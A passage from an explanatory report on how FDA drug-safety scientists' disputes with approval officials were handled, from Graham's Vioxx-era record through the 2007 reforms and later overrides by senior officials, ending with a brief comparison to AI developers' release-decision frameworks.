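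Graham was largely right about Serevent, though the FDA already knew of the danger. A trial of more than 26,000 people had found 13 asthma deaths on Serevent and 3 on a placebo, and the drug had carried a boxed warning since 2003. The danger came mainly from using Serevent without an inhaled steroid. Later trials of about 41,000 patients found that drugs of this type did not cause a significant increase in serious asthma events when patients also took a steroid, and in 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from inhalers that combine the two.

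The dispute over Accutane was about how to keep pregnant women from taking it, since everyone agreed that it caused birth defects. In 2006 the FDA began requiring doctors, pharmacies and patients to join a registry called iPLEDGE, with monthly pregnancy tests for women who could become pregnant. This was close to the controls Graham wanted, although in the 2010s the FDA still received more than 200 reports a year of pregnancies among users. When Roche, the maker, stopped selling the brand, it blamed competition from generics and the cost of lawsuits, so that decision isn't evidence for either side.

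Crestor is the drug he was most clearly wrong about. In 2005 the FDA concluded that its risk of muscle damage was similar to that of other statins, the class of cholesterol drugs it belongs to, and that there was no convincing evidence of serious kidney injury. A trial of nearly 18,000 people, published in 2008, found 44 percent fewer heart attacks, strokes and related events on Crestor than on a placebo. Some doubt about the kidneys remains. In 2022 Jung-Im Shin and colleagues compared the records of more than 900,000 patients and found slightly more kidney failure on Crestor than on atorvastatin, another statin, though the study was observational.

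### Why withdrawals are a poor scorecard

Two of Graham's five drugs left the market for safety reasons. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported that the drug center had withdrawn between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the new drugs it approved in each five-year period from 1983 to 2002. Graham's 40 percent is much higher, but he was choosing from drugs that already had a troubled record, so it should be compared with the withdrawal rate for other suspect drugs.

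Graham told the senators that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs during his career and that only Accutane and Arava were still on sale. This record isn't an independent check on his science either, because he helped bring about many of those withdrawals. They show that he could persuade people or that others shared his concerns.

A drug can also remain on sale after its critics prove partly right. In 2010 the FDA moved Arava's liver warning into a boxed warning. This confirmed that the danger was serious, but not Graham's much higher estimate of how often liver failure occurred or his view that only withdrawal would protect patients. By contrast, the FDA lifted many of its restrictions on Avandia, another drug Graham had studied, when a later review did not confirm the heart risk.

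Whether a drug is withdrawn also depends on how much patients need it. Accutane stayed on the market because little else works as well for severe acne, while Meridia had few defenders. It would be fairer to judge Graham separately on whether he identified a real harm, whether he estimated its size roughly correctly, and whether he proposed the best remedy. He did well at identifying real harms, with Crestor the main exception. He sometimes overestimated their size, as with Arava and probably Vioxx. His remedies are the hardest to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened if the FDA had followed them.

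### Did the antidepressant warning save lives?

The antidepressant warning shows how hard that last question is to answer. The Columbia review had confirmed Mosholder's finding that the drugs increased suicidal thoughts and behavior in children. In 2007 Jeffrey Bridge and his colleagues pooled 27 trials in young people and also found an increase, though a small one. About 3 percent of patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide, compared with 2 percent on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. Bridge and his colleagues thought the benefits of the drugs probably outweighed this risk.

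An accurate warning can still do harm if it frightens people away from treatment, as Temple had feared. In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported that antidepressant prescriptions for young Americans had fallen by about a fifth after the warnings began, and that the youth suicide rate had risen by 14 percent between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that most of the fall in prescriptions came after that rise, and that the suicide rate fell in 2005.

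In 2014, Christine Lu and colleagues used better data, the records of 11 health plans, to compare trends before and after the warnings. Among adolescents, antidepressant use fell 31 percent below the level expected from earlier trends, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22 percent. Suicide deaths did not change. Lu's team treated the poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts, but other researchers objected that they can be accidental and that most suicide attempts do not involve these drugs.

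The strongest recent case against the warning is a 2024 review in *Health Affairs* by Stephen Soumerai and colleagues. They found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and relied on the 11 whose designs they considered good enough, mainly because these had tracked trends from before the warnings. Several found that depression visits, diagnoses and treatment fell, and that poisonings and suicide deaths then rose. The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely, but the only study to measure this found no improvement. The reviewers asked the agency to reconsider the boxed warning. Soumerai and Lu had worked together on the 2014 study, so they were partly reviewing their own research.

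Glen Spielmans and colleagues had defended the warning in 2020, arguing that randomized trials, which showed the increase in suicidal behavior, were better evidence than changes in national trends, which have many possible causes. That is a good reason to believe the drugs carry the risk, but it does not answer the objection that the warning itself may have done harm, because trials cannot measure what happens to teenagers whose parents read the label and never take them to a doctor.

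The decline in treatment after the warning is well established. The warning's effect on deaths is much less certain, because there is no similar group of young Americans unaffected by it to use as a comparison, and many other things also affect suicide rates. The rate among people aged 10 to 24 rose by more than half between 2007 and 2018, an increase that continued long after the warning was issued.

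If the drop in treatment did cost lives, Mosholder's own proposal, which went further than the boxed warning, might have cost more.

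## Did the reforms after 2004 give the safety office more power?

Even people who thought the FDA had mishandled Vioxx disagreed about how much power the drug-safety office should have, because a safety scientist who correctly identifies a harm may still recommend the wrong remedy. Over the next five years, the FDA gained strong new powers over drug companies. The drug-safety office gained a larger role in decisions and could take disagreements with the new-drug office to the director of the drug center, but it did not gain the power to overrule the new-drug office about a drug already on sale.

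### Three proposals

Graham had asked for a safety office that took no part in approvals. In April 2005 Grassley and Senator Christopher Dodd introduced a bill to create one, the Center for Postmarket Drug Evaluation and Research, which would report directly to the FDA's commissioner. The center would have received $500 million over five years, according to FDAnews' *Senate Bill Would Create Independent FDA Drug Safety Center* (2005). The bill would also have let the FDA order trials of drugs already on sale and vet advertisements aimed at consumers. Grassley wanted a center that would "bow to no one but the American consumer", he said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2007).

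Opponents replied that nobody can judge a drug's risks apart from its benefits. In a Senate speech, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments Of 2007*, Kennedy gave the example of methotrexate, which can cause nausea and hair loss. Nobody would prescribe it for athlete's foot, but those side effects may be acceptable in a cancer drug. A separate center could have weighed benefits too, but it would have needed its own specialists in every field the new-drug office already covered.

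The Institute of Medicine agreed with Kennedy on this point. Its recommendation 3.4 was instead that the drug center put a member of the safety staff on every team reviewing a new drug, and give the safety office and the new-drug office joint authority over safety actions after approval. The safety staff would then know the evidence for a drug's benefits, and the new-drug office could not ignore them. But two equal offices can deadlock, and the drug then stays on sale with its old label until someone above them decides.

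The most modest proposal was to improve procedures without changing who had authority. GAO recommended that the FDA track the safety staff's recommendations and what became of them, finish a draft policy on major safety decisions, make its dispute procedure more independent, and clarify when safety staff could speak at advisory committees. The FDA could make these changes without a new law. They would help in the many cases where the offices agreed but worked slowly, but would do less for a safety evaluator whose advice the new-drug office had considered and rejected.

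| Proposal | Who would decide about a drug on sale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety center | The new center | Grassley and Dodd's bill did not pass |
| Joint authority | Both offices together | The Senate rejected it by one vote |
| Better procedure | Usually the new-drug office, after more consultation | The FDA adopted much of it |

By May 2007, when the Senate debated a larger bill on the FDA, Grassley had concluded that lobbying had made a separate center impossible. He offered what he called "a lesser amendment", which would have required the safety office's approval for label changes, further studies and distribution limits for drugs already on sale.

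Opponents of Sen. Chuck Grassley's amendment said the bill already contained a dispute process with strict deadlines. Grassley answered that this process covered disputes between the FDA and companies, not between the FDA's own offices. The Senate defeated the amendment 47 to 46, according to his office's *Grassley wins Senate passage of amendment to strengthen new FDA authority* (2007).

When the Institute of Medicine published its findings, Galson (2006) told his staff in *Statement by Steven Galson, CDER Director* that they offered "a significant opportunity" to reexamine drug safety, though he added that some people had questions about particular recommendations. Two members of the institute's committee later wrote that the FDA's response was incremental progress but did not embrace equality between the work done before a drug's approval and the work done after it.

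### The first attempts: a dispute pilot and an oversight board

The FDA had begun to change its procedures before Congress acted. In November 2004 the drug center started a pilot program for resolving disputes. Any employee who thought a decision could seriously harm public health could ask for a review. The center's ombudsman, an official who handles complaints, consulted the director about whether the case deserved a review. If it did, the director set up a panel of three or four people, one of whom the employee could nominate. The director made the decision after receiving the panel's recommendation.

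GAO doubted that employees would see the dispute process as independent, because the same director helped decide whether to open a case, appointed the panel's chair and made the final ruling. In November 2004 the acting director was Galson, who had called Graham's work "junk science", so Graham would have had little reason to bring a dispute to him.

In spring 2005 the FDA added a Drug Safety Oversight Board to track important safety problems and settle disagreements between offices. Of its 15 voting members, 11 came from the drug center, including three from each of the two offices, and the other four came from elsewhere in the government. Members who had worked on a drug's approval or safety review could not vote on that drug. The board met in private, published short summaries, and advised the center's director, who could reject its advice.

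Grassley complained in a letter to the acting commissioner (in his office's *Grassley Continues Push for Transparency, Accountability and Independence at FDA*, 2005) that the board could not take a drug off the market. He added that only three of the board's 11 members from the drug center came from units not directly involved in reviewing new drugs, and that two of those three had originally worked in the new-drug office. Their earlier jobs do not show bias, and experience in both offices could be useful. GAO's more basic objection was that managers responsible for approvals and safety reviews sat on the board, which reported to the person who oversaw both.

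By February 2006 the board was meeting regularly, but neither it nor the pilot had handled a formal dispute. An FDA official told GAO that the board might still help with problems such as a stalled label change, and might set standards for when a drug needed a boxed warning.

The FDA had also drafted a policy on major safety decisions several years earlier, but had not put it into effect. Under the draft, a safety evaluator who wanted a drug withdrawn would write a memo, and any supervisor who disagreed would have to explain why in writing. Managers from the offices involved would then meet, first at division level, then at office level, and finally with the center's director. But if managers decided at division level that no major action was necessary, the case would go no further.

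### What Congress added in 2007

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act became law in September 2007, and its main safety powers took effect the following March. FDA's *Changing the Future of Drug Safety* (2009), a report to Congress, describes how the agency first used them.

| Action | The FDA's power in 2004 | Its power from March 2008 | First uses, to December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
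| Safety study after approval | Could usually only ask | Can require one | Required for 29 newly approved drugs |
| Label change | Had to negotiate the wording | Can order one | Eight classes of drugs and three single drugs |
| Risk plan, such as restricted distribution | Had to negotiate once the drug was on sale | Can require one | 25 plans, four of which restricted distribution |

The power to order label changes was probably the most important for drugs already on sale. The FDA tells the company about the new risk, and the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks none is needed. If the FDA disagrees, the two sides normally have up to 30 days to discuss it, and the agency then has 15 days to issue an order. Before the FDA had this power, changing the Vioxx label took 22 months. In 2008 the FDA used the power to require fluoroquinolones, a widely used class of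 antibiotics, to carry a boxed warning about torn tendons.

The power to require studies addressed the FDA's dependence on whatever trials a company chose to run. But Congress let the FDA require a trial only after concluding that side-effect reports and its own monitoring of medical records will not answer the question, and then that an observational study will not either. The studies it required for 29 new drugs are also weak evidence that the balance of power changed, because the FDA imposed them when it approved the drugs, and companies had usually agreed to its requests at that stage even before it had this power.

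Companies that disobey can be fined. Grassley persuaded the Senate to raise the proposed minimum from $10,000 to $250,000, arguing that large companies would treat smaller fines as a cost of doing business. Under the final law, fines for a continuing violation can reach $10 million. The Act also authorized $225 million in extra company fees over five years for drug safety. It lifted a rule that had stopped the FDA from spending fees on a drug's safety more than three years after approving it.

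Nearly all these powers belong to the FDA as a whole, so they help the safety office only if the official who signs for the agency wants to use them. The Act mentions the safety office's role mainly in its rules on risk plans, which require certain decisions to involve both the office that reviewed the drug and the office responsible for safety after approval. This gives the safety office a consulting role, which is much weaker than the right to sign off that Grassley had sought.

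Two less noticed provisions did strengthen the position of individual scientists. Managers may not change a scientific review of an application once the review is final. And if a supervisor has not cleared an employee's scientific article within 30 days, the employee may submit it for publication with a disclaimer. Graham had no clear rule like this when his managers held up his Vioxx paper.

The Act also made it harder to overlook a safety signal. The FDA has to screen its database of side-effect reports every two weeks and publish a list of possible new risks each quarter. Outsiders can see from the list that the agency is examining a problem, even if the two offices have not agreed on what to do.

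### The equal-voice agreement

After the Senate rejected joint authority, the drug center adopted its own, weaker version. In June 2008 John Jenkins, head of the new-drug office, and Gerald Dal Pan, head of the safety office, signed FDA's *Memorandum of Agreement*, which committed the center to giving their offices' views "equal weight" on significant safety issues. These included anything that might lead to a withdrawal, a stronger warning, a new limit on use or a required trial. Teams from both offices would handle each issue. If the two office heads could not agree, they would promptly take the dispute to the center's director, with a written record of both positions.

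The safety office also took the lead on observational studies and medication errors. For observational studies, it would judge the design, interpret the results and deal with the company. Its work on medication errors included reviewing proposed brand names, since a pharmacist can dispense the wrong drug when two have similar names. Even in these areas, the office often had to seek agreement, and disputes would go to the center's director.

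The power to approve a drug, add a new use or withdraw an approval did not move to the safety office. The agreement said that some powers to sign letters and approve changes would "eventually" move there, once the office had enough staff and expertise, but it set no date. The agreement did not formally bind the FDA and would lapse after a year unless the center renewed it.

*Separate But Equal*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, said the agreement in many ways codified how the offices already worked together. A year earlier, the offices had debated intensely over Zelnorm, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, after evidence linked it to heart problems. Some companies nevertheless worried that a stronger safety office would make approvals harder to get.

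The reforms changed daily routines more than formal authority. From early 2007 the center tracked safety issues in a database that stored each issue's documents and due dates, so a manager could see when a consult had gone unanswered. The safety office and the new-drug office held 79 joint safety meetings in 2007 and 82 in 2008, nearly five a year for each of the 17 review divisions. Every division also gained a deputy director for safety. These deputies were senior advocates for safety where decisions were made, but they worked for the new-drug office.

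In a July 2009 report, the FDA told Congress that experts from the safety office and the new-drug office now had an equal voice. It added in a footnote that the new-drug office "has the final decision-making and signatory authority" for the applications assigned to it.

GAO examined the arrangement again and reported in late 2009 that the FDA had begun to give the safety office more responsibility but had no adequate plan for transferring the further authority it had promised. GAO recommended a plan with a timetable and steps to ensure the office had enough staff for the work. The criticism was fair, since the FDA was using the office's limited capacity as a reason for delay while also controlling how fast that capacity grew.

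### How a dispute proceeds today

The drug center's procedure, FDA's *Equal Voice* (2010), last revised in August 2025, covers disputes inside the center. The agency-wide rules in FDA (2009), revised in May 2021, cover appeals beyond the center. A dispute might arise if a safety evaluator wants a boxed warning on a drug that damages the liver and the head of a new-drug division plans a milder one.

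1. The division head hears from everyone with relevant expertise and shares his planned decision. He must explain why he disagrees with the safety staff, early enough for them to challenge him.
2. The two sides try to settle the matter informally, for example by meeting or consulting another expert. If they fail, they can bring in managers one level up from each office.
3. The evaluator can start a formal appeal by filing a signed statement of what she disagrees with and why. It must avoid personal attacks and undocumented charges.
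4. A more senior manager rules in writing and takes over the power to sign the decision. The evaluator can keep appealing until she reaches the center's director. A separate route leads straight to the director and a specially formed panel.
5. The director issues a written decision.
6. The evaluator can appeal to the FDA's Office of Scientific Integrity. A board led by the agency's chief scientist reviews the case, and members from the drug center step aside.
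7. The commissioner decides whether the center followed its procedures, considered all the relevant evidence and gave the evaluator a chance to be heard. If it did not, the commissioner can send the case back to the center's director.

These rules fix several problems that safety staff described to GAO. The new-drug office must now respond to recommendations, and evaluators can appeal without anyone's permission. Someone who did not make the original decision must examine it and give reasons.

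In the final appeal, the board and the commissioner review how the center handled the dispute, not whether the drug needs a boxed warning. A center director who followed every rule could therefore reject the evaluator's evidence and still win. The best-known appeal under the agency-wide rules was about whether to approve the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, not whether to strengthen a warning.

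The evaluator also cannot introduce new evidence on appeal. If she reanalyzes the liver data, she has to take the result back to the division head first, even if she used only figures he had already seen. This gives him a chance to answer her argument before the appeal. But disputes about drugs on sale often last for months while new cases arrive, as with Bextra, so the rule could make her start over more than once.

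Work on a decision normally continues during an appeal, which keeps drug approvals on schedule. But when the dispute is about a missing warning, the drug stays on sale without it during the appeal. The agency-wide rules call for a faster route to the center's director in urgent cases but let each center set its own deadlines.

The procedure also depends on people's willingness to use it. The drug center asks staff to seek "alignment", meaning that they support a decision even if they would have made a different one. It tells managers not to press staff to change their views, but a junior evaluator may find it hard to tell a request for support from pressure. Both sets of rules forbid retaliation, but neither covers personnel disputes, so an employee who thinks a manager has punished her must use the separate whistleblower process.

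The agency-wide rules recommend but do not require training supervisors, consulting outside experts and surveying staff on whether the system works. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*, based on 2024 interviews with 30 current and former advisory committee members, recommended making such practices mandatory and bringing in neutral parties from outside the government. Outside experts could judge the science itself, which the commissioner's review does not do, but they would need access to companies' confidential data and enough time to study it.

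### Could the safety office now act alone?

The safety office can act on its own in a few matters. It signs the letters that accept or reject proposed brand names, and its scientists can publish work with a disclaimer if it has not been cleared within 30 days. None of the reforms lets the office add a boxed warning or take a drug off the market when the new-drug office objects.

Under the 2008 agreement, the safety office can keep the new-drug office from having the final say by taking a dispute to the center's director. If the agreement had existed during the dispute over Bextra's boxed warning, the head of the safety office could have gone to the director instead of waiting until the new-drug office was satisfied. If the director had agreed, the FDA could have ordered the warning without the manufacturer's consent. But the agreement required only that disputes go to the director "promptly",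 and it gave the director no deadline.

Avandia was the most visible test of the reforms. When Jenkins and Dal Pan disagreed about it in 2010, Woodcock, who had approved the 2008 agreement as director, restricted Avandia more tightly than the new-drug office wanted. Graham also presented his research on the drug to the advisory committee that July.

That was better treatment than the Arava reviewers and Mosholder received. But Avandia had already attracted years of attention from Congress and the press, which made it difficult to exclude the safety staff. A dispute over a little-known drug might go differently. The FDA does not appear to publish figures on how often the center's director sides with each office.

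### Staff and leadership

The safety office's influence also depends on having enough people to find problems and argue about them. It had 106 staff in 2005. Congress gave it an extra $5 million for fiscal year 2006, which its director planned to spend on safety evaluators and technical staff. By 2009 it had separate divisions for epidemiology, medication errors and risk management, and two for monitoring side effects. That year, the FDA predicted that monitoring drugs on sale would eventually need about as many staff as reviewing new ones. The safety office has grown since but remains much smaller than the new-drug office.

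In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors, but it did not mention the people who monitor drugs after approval or say how many of the jobs were in the safety office. Even if every safety evaluator stayed, losing administrative and communications staff could slow efforts to track problems and warn the public.

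The drug center's leadership was also unstable, with at least five people running it during 2025, some as acting directors. A safety evaluator whose appeal lasted several months that year could have started it under one director and received the decision from another, who would have had to learn the case from the file.

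## What happens when senior officials overrule their own scientists?

The drug center's dispute procedure is designed for disagreements among staff that someone above them can settle. It works less well when the most senior official is a party to the dispute.

### Who may overrule a review team

Federal law gives the power to regulate drugs to the secretary of health and human services, who delegates it to the FDA's commissioner. The commissioner delegates it to center directors, who pass most decisions down to offices and divisions. An official who has delegated a decision can generally take it back. According to Public Citizen, a February 2026 FDA slide on a fast-track program stated that "the management chain may override pursuant to existing procedures".

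When FDA officials overrule their reviewers, regulations require the file on the decision to include the recommendations of the staff who worked on it, any significant differences of opinion, and how officials resolved them. But the agency must publish its reviews of a new drug only if it approves the drug. The public can therefore see when an official approved a new drug against staff advice, but may not learn that an official blocked one that staff wanted to approve.

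### Eteplirsen

In July 2016 Ellis Unger, who ran part of the new-drug office, appealed against drug center director Janet Woodcock's decision to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. They disagreed about whether the drug worked, not whether it was dangerous. Unger's reviewers considered it safe enough to test at much higher doses.

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one in 3,600 boys. Their muscles make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of movement. They lose physical function in childhood and adolescence and die between their teens and their thirties. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to help the cells of about 13 percent of patients make a shortened form of dystrophin.

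The main trial had only 12 patients, and the drug did not improve the distance they could walk in six minutes. Approval therefore depended on a route called accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a substitute measure, or surrogate endpoint, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further studies to confirm the benefit. Everyone agreed that dystrophin was a suitable measure, but they disagreed about how much of it was enough.

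A 2013 article had raised families' hopes by reporting large increases in the share of muscle fibers containing dystrophin, but its method counted a fiber as positive if it held any trace of the protein. When researchers measured the amount of protein instead, patients who had taken the drug for 180 weeks had an average of 0.93 percent of the normal level. In a second trial, 12 patients gave samples before treatment and after 48 weeks. Their dystrophin rose by a statistically significant but small amount, an average of 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the normal level.

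Unger thought patients would need about 10 percent of the normal level of dystrophin to benefit, according to BioPharma Dive. Woodcock replied that earlier studies linking dystrophin to symptoms were too unreliable to set a threshold, and that small amounts probably mattered. She had told an advisory committee in April that the FDA worked hard to avoid approving useless drugs but often gave little thought to the mistake of rejecting effective ones, which mostly hurts patients. The committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. The whole review team opposed it, as did the agency's statisticians and John Jenkins, the head of the new-drug office.

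Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, reported what the agency's dispute board learned about how Woodcock reached her decision. She had leaned toward approval since 2014. She had the reviewers join her at six to 12 meetings with patient groups, which one reviewer found "intimidating". On May 4, before she had seen even drafts of their written reviews, she told them she intended to approve the drug. When she circulated a draft of her decision in July, only three people sent comments. Unger and another reviewer said the team saw no point in arguing because she had made up her mind.

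Unger appealed four days after Woodcock signed. The drug center could have set up a special panel, but the panel would have advised Woodcock, and she and Unger agreed to skip it. The agency's board, led by acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, could examine only how the center had handled the dispute. It found that Unger had an adequate chance to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the evidence, so it did not recommend sending the decision back to her.

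The board still worried that Woodcock's actions "could have chilled scientific debate". It pointed out that nobody except Woodcock had reviewed Unger's scientific objections, and that she had resolved the conflict in her own favor. It urged Robert Califf, the commissioner, to examine the science himself or appoint a panel of experts, including some from other FDA centers. Borio added that she thought the data did not justify approval.

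Califf upheld Woodcock's decision in September. He wrote that a commissioner should overrule a center director only if the available evidence could not support the director's decision. He was troubled that Woodcock had talked to the board about Sarepta's need for money, but after raising this with her he concluded that she had based her decision on the science. He later explained he "didn't think a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016).

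Califf had good reason to be cautious about deciding himself which drugs to approve, but the board had offered him a way to have independent experts examine the science. Instead he asked only whether the evidence could support Woodcock's conclusion, without judging whether it was better than Unger's. Safety staff who lose a dispute before the center's director could face the same limited review.

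The FDA required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm that eteplirsen helped patients. Five years later, the company had not finished it.

In 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled his staff to widen the use of Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne. A commentator in BioCentury's *FDA's different Peter principle problem* complained that center directors could now justify approving a treatment for a terrible disease with "any glimmer of positive data". Marks's reviewers had mainly doubted that Elevidys worked. But in 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment, and the FDA added a boxed warning and limited Elevidys to patients who could still walk. Doubts about benefit also matter for safety, because a serious risk is much harder to justify if the treatment may not work.

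### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab over the objections of its statisticians and outside advisers. Biogen had stopped two identical trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one trial suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other did not. The FDA's medical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not. In November 2020, 10 of the 11 advisory committee members who voted rejected that trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain.

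The FDA then granted the drug accelerated approval because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had never voted on whether that effect was likely to help patients, and three members resigned in protest. About 40 percent of trial patients on the high dose had already shown swelling or small bleeds on brain scans, though most had no serious symptoms. Biogen announced in 2024 that it was giving up the drug.

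Unlike eteplirsen, aducanumab had the support of many FDA scientists, including the medical reviewers and most members of an internal council of senior drug-center officials. Because other FDA scientists disagreed, a rule requiring officials to follow their scientists' advice would not have settled whether to approve the drug.

### Political appointees since 2025

Woodcock and Marks were career officials. Since 2025, people whom the Trump administration brought into the FDA have overruled career staff on several products.

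Vinay Prasad, Marks's successor, limited new COVID-19 vaccines to older people and those at higher risk, although his reviewers had supported wider use. He recorded his reasons in memos labeled as a center director's override, so outsiders could read them and compare them with the reviewers' reasons. A health department spokesperson told CBS News that saying he had overruled FDA scientists was "a distortion of the facts," and that he had weighed all the evidence and made a judgment.

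Staff at the FDA's drug center wanted to approve Sanofi's drug Tzield for patients aged eight and older with stage 3 type 1 diabetes, the stage when symptoms usually appear. Tracy Beth Høeg, a physician and epidemiologist who became the center's acting director in December 2025, blocked the approval because she thought the drug was too risky. According to a 2026 FDA memo, the reviewers presented a trial showing that Tzield affected C-peptide, a measure of how much insulin the body still makes, and they thought this effect was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. They also presented data on infections, cancer and other harms, and concluded that these were unlikely to be related to the drug.

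Høeg thought the risks outweighed the benefits for these patients. She was particularly concerned about cancer and Epstein-Barr virus, which can reactivate when a drug weakens the immune system. Sanofi said that three of more than 1,000 patients treated over 30 years had developed cancer, and that nobody had established that the drug caused it. Without a comparison group, three cases are weak evidence for or against a link between the drug and cancer.

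The administration fired Høeg in May 2026. The FDA then approved wider use of Tzield under her successor, Michael Davis, BioSpace reported. The next month, Davis released a memo describing how she repeatedly overruled career staff without documenting the evidence for her decisions, according to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026).

Like Graham, Høeg was unwilling to treat a drug as safe just because nobody had proved that it caused a serious harm. Her caution had some basis, since the benefit rested on a surrogate endpoint and some of the patients would be children. But Graham had to persuade other people with a written analysis that they could challenge, while Høeg could stop the approval herself. If Davis's account is right, she left her reviewers little to check. He had a stake in that account, however, because the center reversed her decision after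 he took over.

### The peptide policy

In October 2026 the health department overruled the FDA's scientists on peptides, a large group of compounds that includes some approved medicines. Wellness companies promote unapproved, injectable versions for building muscle and healing injuries. In 2023 the FDA had added more than a dozen peptides to a list of substances that pharmacies should not use in compounding, the making of customized medicines. It cited risks including allergic reactions, kidney damage and tumor growth. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. calls himself a "big fan" of peptides and has described using one, BPC-157, for a muscle injury.

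In July, FDA scientists unanimously advised an outside committee against letting pharmacies compound four of these peptides, according to AJMC (2026). There was almost no evidence from human trials. Fortune (2026) reported that the committee narrowly voted to ease access to several of the peptides, and that most of its eight new members had financial ties to the industry.

Six people familiar with the Trump administration's policy on peptides, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that most of the FDA's scientific staff opposed it and had little part in drafting it (Perrone, 2026, *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access*). The department first wanted the FDA to issue a regulation adding the peptides to a list of substances considered safe for compounding, but FDA officials warned that their scientists would not support that. On October 28,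 the department instead published a policy directing the FDA not to take action against pharmacies selling about half a dozen peptides.

FDA staff did give technical help, and the department accepted several of their safeguards. Pharmacies must buy ingredients from factories registered with the FDA, check the chemical identity of what they sell and collect reports of side effects.

Kennedy mainly argues that Americans are already injecting "gray market" peptides from China and other countries, so they would be better off buying them from American pharmacies. That is reasonable with respect to contamination and mislabeling. But a pure dose of BPC-157 could still promote tumors, and people who would never order a vial from an unknown supplier may buy one from a pharmacy. Whether the policy reduces harm depends on how many new users it attracts, which nobody knows yet.

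The policy was only an instruction to the FDA not to enforce its rules, so no official had to sign a finding that the peptides were safe, and an FDA scientist who disagreed would have had no such finding to challenge. The agency's dispute procedure also ends with the commissioner, so scientists cannot use it to appeal against the health secretary.

*Quelle surprise! Trump and RFK Jr. are overruling FDA scientists* (Gorski, 2026) treats a *New York Times* report from that December as confirmation that Kennedy was weakening the FDA on everything except vaccines. But politicians and FDA scientists sometimes agree. FDA staff recommended approving several flavored vapes from Glas, and the White House wanted wider access to such products. Commissioner Marty Makary's office delayed the decision, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Articles Accuse Makary of Putting Reputation Over Science*. The FDA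 eventually approved flavored vapes, and Makary resigned in May 2026, reportedly over that decision.

### Should one official be able to decide?

The FDA's critics in 2004 wanted someone above the new-drug office to overrule its scientists more often. If a center director always deferred to the staff who had approved a drug, the safety office would have no one to appeal to.

Senior officials are also more accountable than reviewers, at least in principle, because Congress can question them and a president can replace them. They may correct for excessive caution as well. A reviewer who helps approve a harmful drug may have to explain it to a congressional committee, but patients who die waiting for a useful one are much harder to identify. For families with no other treatment for Duchenne, the danger of waiting was the main reason to support Woodcock. Unger answered that approval could also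 hurt patients by giving them false hope and discouraging companies from developing better drugs.

These are good reasons to let someone overrule a review team, but they do not justify announcing a decision before the reviews are written or leaving no record of the evidence.

Public Citizen wants career scientists to lead decisions about individual products. Under that arrangement, the FDA would probably have rejected eteplirsen and the peptide policy, and approved Tzield. But career scientists can be wrong, and they often disagree with each other, as they did about aducanumab and Vioxx.

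Another approach is to have several people decide together. If the FDA offices that reviewed eteplirsen had voted, they would have rejected it, but the council that considered aducanumab mostly supported it. The result also depends on who votes. Makary's voucher program, which promised to review selected drugs, including Tzield, in one or two months, moved decisions from the usual experts to teams drawn from several disciplines. In Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), Michael Blum, a former deputy director in the drug-safety office, and the law professor Edward Rubin warned that these teams might lack expertise in the drug under review and that political appointees could decide which companies received vouchers.

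Requiring more people to agree can protect patients before a drug is approved, because a deadlock keeps the drug off the market, but after approval a deadlock leaves it on sale. The FDA could require several offices to agree before approving a drug, but require fewer to agree before ordering a warning. An independent panel could rule on the science when the center's director is a party to the dispute, as Borio's board suggested for eteplirsen.

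The FDA could adopt such rules itself, but its leaders could also drop them. In 2026 acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas promised patient groups that he would listen more to career staff about approvals (Endpoints News, *Acting FDA commissioner pledges to prevent political interference in rare disease meeting*). On November 30 the administration named a different acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, who has ties to Kennedy (CBS News, *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*, 2026). Only Congress could write limits that also bind the health secretary, because the FDA's power over drugs comes from him.

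## How does the position of safety teams inside AI developers compare?

The FDA judges drugs that other organizations make, whereas an AI developer trains its own models, tests them for danger and decides whether to release them. Its safety staff are therefore more like the safety department of a drug company such as Merck than like Graham's office. No US agency has to approve an AI model before it goes on sale, so the developer usually makes the final decision.

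OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make some of the most capable models, each publish a framework for handling the worst risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Each framework sets out what the company will test for and who decides how to respond to the results.

### Who can stop a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and may reject the recommendation. This resembles the FDA's arrangement in 2004, when the safety staff advised the new-drug office, which made the decisions.

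OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can overrule management. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's safety framework would allow it. The FDA's drug-safety office never had that power. But the committee's members are part-time directors who depend on the company for most of their information, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced that they have ever stopped a release.

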